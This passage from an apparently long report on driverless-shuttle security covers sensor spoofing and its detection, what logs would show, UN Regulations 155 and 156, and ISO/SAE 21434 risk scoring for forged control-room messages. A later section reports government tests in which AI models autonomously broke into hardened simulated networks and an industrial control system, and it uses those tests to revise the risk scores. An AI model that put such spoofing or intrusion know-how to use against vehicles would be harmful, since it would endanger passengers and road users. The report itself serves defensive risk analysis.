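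An attacker could shift the position slowly, by 0.04 metres a second. The difference that the wheel check permits grows faster than that, so the check would never raise an alarm. The lidar check would raise one after 7.5 seconds, when the shuttle is 0.3 metres off its line, because errors in matching a fixed map do not add up as wheel errors do. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) sets its thresholds at the largest differences found between satellite data and the vehicle's sensors. This avoids many false alarms, but it also lets an attacker introduce differences up to those thresholds without being detected.

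In this example, the wheels and lidar agree and the satellite position is probably wrong. On open ground, where the lidar match is poor, the software might have only the wheel data to compare with the satellite position and could not determine which was right. It would then be sensible for the shuttle to slow down at once, and to stop if the difference kept growing.

### How well the defences work

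Comparing readings from different kinds of sensor is the most broadly useful defence, because a signal that fools one kind usually doesn't affect the others. EasyMile told UST that it uses lidars from three suppliers, partly because they work at different wavelengths. This makes an attack harder only where the lidars' fields of view overlap. Sato and colleagues point out that only one lidar probably scans each area around a vehicle, and that an attacker could use several devices.

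A camera or radar is a better check on a lidar than another lidar, provided the software gives it enough weight. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, one condition for a hidden object to lead to a collision is that lidar dominates the combined result. Giving the camera equal weight would cause problems at night, when it may miss a pedestrian the lidar has detected. Yahia and colleagues suggest slowing down until the conflict between the sensors is resolved, which would also have been an appropriate response to the parked bicycle in Eiheiji. They also tried a thermal camera, which showed the mirror as a cool patch on the warm road and nothing at the false car's apparent position. Hot weather can reduce the contrast between the mirror and the road.

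*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) describes another check, which compares whole manoeuvres implied by the satellite positions, such as turns, with camera pictures and vehicle sensor data. This should expose a false turn, but is less suited to the slow sideways drift in the example, where the shuttle appears to drive straight on.

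Tests in the Czech city of Ostrava, reported in 2026, included comparing sensor data with a map. The tests ended a three-year project called Secure-Ride, which used an experimental automated vehicle and a city bus with a smart camera, mainly to test warnings about pedestrians and cyclists. The mapping company CEDA supplied detailed maps of the test area. Its chief executive, Radovan Prokeš, told Lupa.cz that the system can recognise differences between the map and sensor data that may result from tampering, and allows the vehicle to react safely. The system then reports the differences to a threat database that other systems can use.

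Lupa.cz does not report the number of trials, the detection rate or the number of false alarms, so the tests support the idea but give little indication of how well it works. A map check can detect that a building appears to have moved, but it cannot reveal a hidden pedestrian, because pedestrians are not on the map. A new construction fence may cause the same mismatch as an attack. The shared database could help, since several shuttles reporting a mismatch at the same place would give the operator good reason to send someone to look.

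Signal authentication checks where a signal came from. The patterned pulses in newer lidars are a simple form of it, but manufacturers introduced them to prevent interference between lidars, not attacks. Sato and colleagues explain that a more complex pattern needs more laser power, which may endanger people's eyes, or leaves less power for measuring distance. Europe's Galileo satellite positioning system began a public authentication service in 2025. It lets a receiver check that a navigation message is genuine, but an attacker can still cause errors by recording genuine signals and retransmitting them a moment later.

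A receiver can also check the direction a signal comes from. The European Space Agency's *Final Presentation “Cybersecure GNSS for Autonomous Mobility”* (2025) describes a project that used several antennas to test whether each signal came from the part of the sky where the satellite should be. In open areas, the system detected more than 95 percent of false signals, with fewer than 5 percent false alarms. It detected them within five seconds, with the transmitter up to 250 to 300 metres away. A shuttle at 18 km/h covers 25 metres in five seconds, so it still needs its wheel sensors and lidar to keep it on course. If the false-alarm rate applied to each five-second check, 5 percent would mean 36 false alarms an hour. An alarm should therefore make the software rely on the shuttle's other sensors first, rather than stop the shuttle every time.

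### When the attacker wants the shuttle to stop

Stopping protects people from a shuttle that has lost its position or whose lidar is unreliable, but it also gives an attacker an easy way to disrupt the service. Benyahya and colleagues write that the Geneva shuttle stops immediately when it loses the satellite signal, so anyone with a jammer could block it. The Autoware vehicle that stopped for a false wall could not continue until the researchers switched off their laser.

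The attacker may only want to embarrass the operator, or may want to block an ambulance or trap passengers in an isolated place. A sudden stop can also injure a standing passenger, as in the pilot by Zhong and colleagues.

Benyahya and colleagues recommend an offline mode in which the shuttle can move to the roadside or a suitable place for passengers to get off. This is a good response to jamming if the lidar and wheel sensors still give the same position. It is riskier if the lidar itself may be under attack, because the shuttle could drive into an object the lidar has not detected. The software might first slow the shuttle to walking pace, and continue to a safe place only if the cameras and radar also show a clear path. Otherwise, the shuttle has to stay where it is and somebody has to go to it.

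### What the log and the supervisor's screen would show

Each deception leaves different traces, provided the recorder keeps the relevant data.

| Deception | What a detailed log could show | What a remote supervisor could see |
|---|---|---|
| Laser hides a pedestrian | No pedestrian, or one that appears only now and then, and a random scatter of lidar points | The pedestrian on the video, but no request for help |
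| Laser or mirror creates an obstacle | A detected object, perhaps with high confidence, and firm braking | A shuttle standing in front of an empty road |
| Mirror hides a cone | Lidar points that look like ordinary road | Probably the mirror, if the picture is clear enough |
| False satellite position | A position on the route that disagrees with the wheels and lidar | A symbol on the correct line of the map, while the kerb gets closer on the video |
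| Jammed satellite signal | A loss of signal, followed by a stop | A stationary shuttle with a positioning fault |
| Altered sign | A wrong sign, read with high confidence | The altered sign, if it is legible |

A supervisor would recognise a false obstacle most easily, because the shuttle would report it and wait. But steam or a dirty sensor could produce the same picture, so the supervisor might approve the shuttle's request to continue without investigating further. If an attack hid a pedestrian, the shuttle would not request help, and even a supervisor who was watching would have only a second or two to react. People cannot see the infrared laser, so the screen might show nothing suspicious.

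Some rules require short lists of events, which leave out what the lidar measured. Under UN Regulation No. 185, a stop for a false wall might not trigger the recording of images and sensor data.

Even with a full list of detected objects, an investigator might mistake an attack for a perception fault. There is no sign of intrusion on the computers, the log is intact, and the software has responded normally to the data it received. Pedestrians are also missed when there is no attack, as happened in the control runs by Sato and colleagues. According to Yahia and colleagues, a false object that only the lidar detects resembles the disagreements between sensors that occur in everyday driving. The mirror or laser may also be gone before anyone visits the site.

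Raw lidar data would make the distinction easier. Sato and colleagues note that their hiding attack leaves a distinctive random pattern, which software should be able to detect. If the pedestrian's echoes are present in the raw data, the detection software probably failed. If they are missing, the cause could be the sensor, the weather or an attack, and the investigator has to compare the scan with camera images and with earlier trips past the same place. A mirror is harder to identify this way because its echoes are real reflections of the shuttle's own laser light.

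An investigator could also mistake a software fault for an attack. A manufacturer whose software missed a pedestrian would have a reason to suggest that somebody had interfered with the lidar. Investigators should therefore look for positive evidence, such as the random pattern, a mirror on the video or similar faults in other vehicles nearby, before accepting an attack as the cause.

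## How security rules apply to a shuttle's remote link

Unlike a laser or mirror beside the road, which the manufacturer cannot control, a forged control-room message has to pass through a mobile connection and several computers that the manufacturer and the operator can secure. UN Regulations No. 155 on cyber security and No. 156 on software updates require manufacturers to manage such risks. Neither prescribes how to judge which attacks matter most, and many manufacturers do this with the risk method in the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434.

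### An audited company and an approved vehicle

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) covers cars, buses and lorries with at least one electronic control unit, which in practice includes every shuttle. Before a vehicle can be approved, an authority audits the manufacturer's cyber security management system, meaning its procedures and responsibilities for finding and reducing risks. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can check again or withdraw it at any time.

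The manufacturer must assess the risks to the vehicle's critical parts, to the connections between them and to the vehicle's exchanges with external systems, such as a control room. It must then protect the vehicle against those risks and test the protection. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample vehicle, either alone or together with the manufacturer. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer ignored a listed threat or tested too little.

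An annex lists the threats that every manufacturer has to consider. Several of them concern a shuttle's remote link directly.

| Listed threat | Example on a shuttle service | Measure in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| False or replayed messages | An outsider sends the shuttle an old permission to proceed | The vehicle must check that messages are genuine and unaltered |
| Misuse of remote functions | An outsider sends a stop command | Security controls on systems with remote access |
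| Intrusion into back-end servers | Someone breaks into the control room's computers | Controls against unauthorised access |
| Abuse of privileges by staff | An employee approves a dangerous manoeuvre on purpose | Controls against insiders |
| Denial of service | Someone floods the connection with useless data | Means to detect the attack and recover |
| Malicious messages inside the vehicle | A compromised modem sends commands to the brakes | The manufacturer "should" consider ways to detect them |

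If a listed measure is irrelevant or too weak for a particular vehicle, the manufacturer has to use another one. For example, the list also includes false satellite signals, and an authenticity check alone is too weak against them.

After the sale, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles for attacks, respond "within a reasonable timeframe" and report to the authority at least once a year. The vehicle must also provide data for forensic analysis of attempted or successful attacks. Unlike the rules on driving recorders, No. 155 does not list the data required. To investigate a forged permission, an analyst would want the message, its time and serial number, the sender's credentials, and the reason the shuttle accepted or rejected it. Rejected messages are worth keeping too, preferably in a tamper-evident log, since a series of them may be the first sign of an attack.

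These duties last until no vehicle of the type is still in operation, which can be long after production ends. According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN negotiators had a written request before them in 2026 for guidance on the legal basis of such duties after production has ended. If a manufacturer closes, as Local Motors did, nobody may be left to carry out the duties. An operator could ask for a purchase contract under which a third party holds the source code and signing keys, but that party would become another target for attackers.

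### What No. 156 adds for software updates

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires a second management system, for software updates. The German software company itemis explains that the regulation also covers updates a technician loads by cable. It would therefore apply to EasyMile's practice of loading updates on site, as well as to updates over a mobile network.

The manufacturer must assess whether each update affects the vehicle's existing approval. If it does, the approval may need an extension. An update that made a shuttle brake only when two sensors agree would surely need close assessment, even if its signature was valid and it installed without errors. The manufacturer must also protect updates from tampering and be able to restore the previous state if an installation fails.

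Each approved system has a software identification number. For example, the number for steering software begins with "RX79" because UN Regulation No. 79 covers steering, according to UL, a certification company. The manufacturer must be able to show which program versions each number stands for.

No. 156 does not give the transport operator a veto over updates, so an operator that wants one has to put it in the contract.

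### Shuttles built in small numbers

The UN text of No. 155 has no exception for small production runs, but it makes an allowance for older designs. If an authority approved a bus or car before July 2024 and the manufacturer could not have developed it under a certified management system, the manufacturer only had to show that it had considered cyber security adequately. According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026.

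The requirements a particular shuttle had to meet depend on how it was approved. The EU approves most driverless shuttles under its small-series scheme, which has its own technical requirements, and a trial vehicle running under a national exemption may have no type approval. A buyer should therefore ask which parts of No. 155 and No. 156 the authority checked.

Compliance also costs more per vehicle when a manufacturer sells few of them. If the audits, risk assessment and tests cost 600,000 euros, a manufacturer that sells 30 shuttles has to recover 20,000 euros from each one, while a carmaker that sells 60,000 cars has to recover only 10 euros per car. Shared components with their own approval would be a better way to cut this cost than an exemption, because a driverless shuttle depends more on its remote link than an ordinary car does. GlobalAutoRegs reports that UN negotiators set up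 a subgroup in April 2026 to work on such components and on vehicles built in stages by several companies.

### Who is responsible for the control room

Regulation No. 155 requires the manufacturer to consider attacks on back-end servers, which include a control room's computers. But the British Vehicle Certification Agency's guidance, *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, says that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under the regulation. The manufacturer is supposed to identify risks from its suppliers and pass security requirements on to them, usually by contract.

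This works reasonably well if the manufacturer runs the control room or hires a company to do it. If a city's transport company buys the shuttles and sets up its own control room, the manufacturer has much less influence, because the operator is its customer. It can refuse to connect a shuttle to an insecure control room, but a small manufacturer seems unlikely to do this to one of its few buyers. In April 2026, negotiators also considered proposals on the remote operation of automated vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

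The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 could fill part of this gap because it applies to organisations instead of vehicle types. In road transport, it covers traffic control authorities and operators of intelligent transport systems. These organisations must manage their security risks, including those from suppliers, and give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. A shuttle control room could plausibly count as an intelligent transport system, depending on how each country applies the definition. The directive generally exempts organisations with fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover of up to 10 million euros. A large city's transport company might therefore have to comply, while a small contractor using the same software for a rural town would not.

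Britain is preparing a similar law. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will cover companies that manage other organisations' IT and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill may cover a firm that runs a control room's computers but not the staff who supervise the shuttles.

An operator should not wait for lawyers to settle the question, because the contract can set out who secures each computer between the supervisor's desk and the shuttle's brakes, who may inspect it, and who reports incidents to whom.

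### How ISO/SAE 21434 rates a risk

The standard's method starts with a function of the vehicle, such as receiving instructions from the control room. The analyst lists the harm that could follow if someone interfered with that function, then the threats that could cause the harm and the possible ways to carry out each threat. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) says the manufacturer should finish with a cybersecurity case, a documented argument that the vehicle is secure. The standard describes these steps in general terms, without worked cases for particular vehicles, as *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) notes, so two competent analysts can reach different results.

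The analyst rates harm to safety, finances, operations and privacy, each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. For safety, moderate means light or moderate injuries, while severe includes deaths.

The feasibility of an attack depends on five factors, listed in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025). An annex to the standard suggests points for each factor, with more points for harder attacks.

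| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layperson 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made items 9 |

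A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The analyst then combines harm and feasibility into a risk from 1 to 5. The table, based on an example in the standard, shows how feasible an attack must be to reach each risk:

| Risk | If the harm is severe | If it is major | If it is moderate | If it is negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | High feasibility | – | – | – |
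| 4 | Medium | High | – | – |
| 3 | Low | Medium | High | – |
| 2 | Very low | Low | Low or medium | – |
| 1 | – | Very low | Very low | Any |

### A false stop and a false permission

An attacker who can forge a message from a shuttle's control room could order the shuttle to stop or give it permission to move into the oncoming lane to pass a parked van. The ratings below are judgements for an ordinary town route at 18 km/h.

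| Kind of harm | False stop | False permission |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Moderate: a standing passenger may fall | Severe: the shuttle may hit a cyclist or an oncoming car |
| Operations | Major: the service halts until staff have checked the shuttle | Moderate |
| Finances | Moderate | Major |
| Privacy | Negligible | Negligible |
| Highest rating | Major | Severe |

The route can change these ratings. A false stop on a level crossing could kill everyone on board, so its safety rating there would be severe. A false stop does the least harm on a route where the vehicle can always reach a safe stop on its own, which is the condition Brettin and colleagues propose for remote driving.

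Without defences, the shuttle accepts any message in the right format. An attacker with ordinary equipment and some skill might need up to a month to learn the format from restricted documents. This gives 4 points for time, 3 for expertise, 3 for knowledge, 1 for an easy opportunity and 0 for equipment:

4 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 11

The attack is therefore highly feasible, and its risk is 4 for the false stop and 5 for the false permission. *Autonomous Vehicle Security* (2024) reports that in a 2015 test of a broadly similar attack, researchers remotely gained control of a Jeep Cherokee's braking and steering through its infotainment system, which accepted commands over the mobile network without checking who had sent them.

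### Defences for the link

Mutual authentication lets the shuttle and the control room check each other's identity. Each has a secret key and a certificate from a body that both trust. The shuttle sends a random number, the control room signs it with its secret key, and the shuttle checks the signature using the certificate. The control room then checks the shuttle in the same way. Both checks are necessary because, if only the shuttle checked, an attacker could send the control room a false video of an empty road and get a supervisor to approve a dangerous manoeuvre.

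*Enabling automated driving by ICT infrastructure* (Buchholz, Strohbeck and colleagues, 2020) describes a design for a European research project that includes certificates of this kind. The design also manages access rights, supervises security centrally and routes some outside traffic through an intermediary, so that the vehicle does not have to deal with every service provider directly.

Encryption keeps outsiders from watching the video, listening to passengers' conversations or reading the supervisor's messages. It mainly protects privacy, since encrypting a message does not by itself prove who sent it. An attacker can also record an encrypted permission and send it again later without decrypting it.

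To stop an attacker from reusing an old reply, the shuttle attaches a new random number to each request, and the control room must include the same number in its signed reply. If the shuttle asks to pass a van at 08:14 and an attacker replays the supervisor's reply beside another van at 09:30, the numbers do not match and the shuttle rejects it. Each reply also has an expiry time, because an attacker could hold back a genuine reply with the right number until a cyclist has entered the lane.

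These checks don't help if an intruder has taken over the control room's computers or a supervisor is acting maliciously, because the false message then comes from the genuine control room. The shuttle therefore needs limits on what it will accept from anyone. If the service uses only remote assistance, the software should have no command for remote steering. It should accept a permission only in answer to its own open request, for the place that request concerns, and only after the shuttle's sensors have confirmed that the lane is clear.

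A stop command is harder to limit, because a supervisor who has seen a passenger trapped in a door needs the shuttle to stop at once. For less urgent cases, the control room could send a separate command to stop at the next safe place. The shuttle could also limit how hard it brakes on a remote command when its sensors detect no obstacle. That would protect standing passengers in some false stops, but it would slightly lengthen the stopping distance in a real emergency.

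Separate onboard networks limit the damage if an attacker gets into the modem or the passenger screen. A gateway filters messages between these devices and the driving computers, much like the firewall that Ruter is developing, but it cannot stop a false permission that looks genuine. According to *Autonomous Vehicle Security*, later protective measures included separating networks more strongly and isolating the channels that control the vehicle.

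Intrusion detection looks for signs that the other defences have failed. Some detectors compare messages with known attacks, and others learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm when it changes. The second kind can catch new attacks but can also raise many false alarms. If a shuttle receives 20 messages a second for 12 hours a day, its detector checks 864,000 messages. Even if it wrongly flags only one in 100,000, that is about nine false alarms per shuttle per day, and staff will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

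A false permission from an intruder in the control room could look normal to such a detector. Comparing each permission with a separate record of what the supervisor pressed would be more useful. If the shuttle received a permission that nobody at the desk gave, the operator should suspend all permissions and find out why.

### The same two messages after the defences

With these defences in place, an outsider can no longer simply imitate the control room, so the easiest attack is probably through the control room's own computers. Before recent AI models, an analyst might have assumed that such an attack would take an expert up to six months and require confidential knowledge of the system.

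| Factor | No defences | False stop, with defences | False permission, with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 17 | 17 |
| Expertise | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Opportunity | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 34 | 40 |
| Feasibility | High | Very low | Very low |

The permission scores higher on opportunity than the false stop because, unlike the stop, it requires the attacker to wait for a request and the shuttle's sensors to miss whatever is in the lane. The risk falls from 4 to 1 for the stop and from 5 to 2 for the permission.

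The low score for the stop command is a little misleading, because an attacker who cannot forge the command may get much the same result by jamming the connection. Many shuttles stop when they lose contact, and no form of authentication prevents jamming.

The method can also underrate an attack on a whole fleet if the analyst considers one vehicle at a time. An intruder in the control room could stop every shuttle at once. If 30 shuttles stop and two staff each need 20 minutes to reach and check one, the last passengers wait five hours. The analyst should therefore rate a fleet-wide stop as a separate threat, probably with severe operational harm.

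### When an expert attack takes hours

The time and expertise an attack requires account for up to 27 of the method's 57 possible points. Counting them makes sense as long as skilled attackers are scarce and have more valuable targets than a small shuttle service. Evidence from December 2026 suggests that analysts can no longer assume this.

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, describes a test called Zero Energy in which two OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network. The institute did not test vehicles. The network was better protected than those in the institute's earlier tests and had no deliberately planted way in. Security specialists helped build the test, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

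The models had to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

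A shuttle's control room is an office network with unusual duties, so the result is more relevant to it than to the shuttle's onboard computers. Suppose an attacker with a similar model needs a week instead of six months, and ordinary skill instead of an expert's. The score for a false stop becomes:

1 + 3 + 7 + 4 + 0 = 15

The false stop now has medium feasibility, which raises its risk from 1 to 3. The false permission now scores 21, which is low feasibility and also gives a risk of 3. Most of the change comes from the time factor, which drops by 16 points when the time needed falls from six months to a week. Even if the attack still needed an expert, the false stop would score 18 and remain at medium feasibility.

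The knowledge score may also be too high. The models in Zero Energy received only their objective and worked out the rest themselves. If a model could find the confidential details of a control room in the same way, the analyst might give 3 points for knowledge instead of 7. Feasibility would then be high for the stop and medium for the permission, and both risks would reach 4, even though the operator had not removed any defences.

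These new scores are assumptions, and the test had important limits. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models access to internal systems from the start, but not to login details. Help Net Security reports that the network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most company networks, and that one of its Windows protections was switched off. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

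However, a small operator's control room may well have weaker protection than Zero Energy and no security team at night. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that the institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Low costs also make small targets more attractive. At $168 a run, an attacker could try 100 small operators for about $17,000, not counting the cost of gaining initial access to each.

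Two other tests involve systems more like a vehicle. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a test on a simulated industrial control system, which uses computers to run machinery as a shuttle does, in 3 of 10 tries. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the most difficult category. These results don't show that a model could take over a shuttle, but they make it unwise to assume that attacks on physical systems will remain slow and expensive.

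Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download, to have comparable skills during 2027. An attacker could run one without the safeguards and monitoring of a commercial service. He advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. A shuttle manufacturer that received its No. 155 certificate in mid-2025 could hold it until mid-2028, but the regulation also requires the manufacturer to keep its risk assessment current. The authority could reasonably ask for a new assessment now.

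The NCSC also wants organisations to repair known flaws within hours. That is realistic for a control room's ordinary servers, which need no type approval. It is much harder for the shuttle, because No. 156 requires the manufacturer to assess each change and a bad update could cause a crash. The operator may have to restrict the remote link or stop the service until the repair is ready.

The safest defences do not weaken as expertise gets cheaper. For instance, a small device at the supervisor's desk could hold the signing key and approve a manoeuvre only when someone physically presses a button. Even an intruder with full control of the network could not then issue permissions alone. The intruder might still trick the supervisor with a false picture, so the shuttle should also sign its video and make its own check of the lane. Manufacturers and operators can also use AI models to test their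 own systems, and at these prices even a small operator could afford to do so regularly.

### Whether the rules have made vehicles safer from attack

No published study appears to have compared successful attacks on vehicles approved under No. 155 with those on older vehicles. The comparison would be difficult because newer vehicles have more connections, researchers tend to examine new models, and a manufacturer that monitors its vehicles properly will discover attacks it would once have missed. A rise in reported attacks could therefore mean worse security or better detection.

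The regulation has probably had some effect on how companies work, because they cannot sell a vehicle without identifying the risks and showing what they did about them. It also lets authorities refuse or withdraw approval. Approval is evidence that a company has worked on security, but it does not show how long the shuttle would withstand a skilled attacker.

Critics object that the rules certify a company's procedures more than the vehicle's resistance to attack. The wording partly supports them, because No. 155 requires "appropriate" and "proportionate" measures but sets no minimum that a vehicle must withstand, unlike a crash test, which sets a speed. Yutong, for example, says its update system is certified under No. 156, which does not forbid the kind of access that Ruter found.

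The authority has to test a real vehicle as well as read documents. A fixed test would go out of date quickly, and manufacturers would design vehicles to pass it, whereas a manufacturer with a good management system can respond to new attacks. Before authorities first use their assessment methods, they must share them in a common database, along with the minimum performance they expect, and other countries can comment.

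This answers part of the criticism, but the authority concentrates its tests on the risks that the manufacturer's own assessment rates as high. In the worked example, the false permission had a risk of only 2 under the older assumptions, so an authority might never have tested it. An outdated assessment can therefore lead to a weak test that the vehicle passes. The authority may also test other risks, and it should choose some of them without regard to the manufacturer's ratings, especially those that involve the remote link.

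According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany reported a case in 2026 in which one authority had certified a manufacturer's management system and another had approved the vehicle, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. Germany wanted to require one authority to do both. Britain objected that this would have serious consequences for manufacturers that work with several authorities, and suggested that authorities share information better instead. In May, the two countries joined France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in proposing amendments on the subject.

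Germany's rule would make it clearer who has to act when something goes wrong, while Britain's would avoid repeated audits of the same company. A small shuttle manufacturer with one factory and one model should have little trouble using a single authority.

Authorities could collect better evidence quickly. Manufacturers must already report at least once a year on new attacks and whether their protections still work. Authorities could publish combined figures from these reports without naming companies or revealing unrepaired flaws. They could also hire independent testers to attack a few approved shuttles and their control rooms each year, and publish how many attacks succeeded and how long the manufacturers took to fix the flaws.
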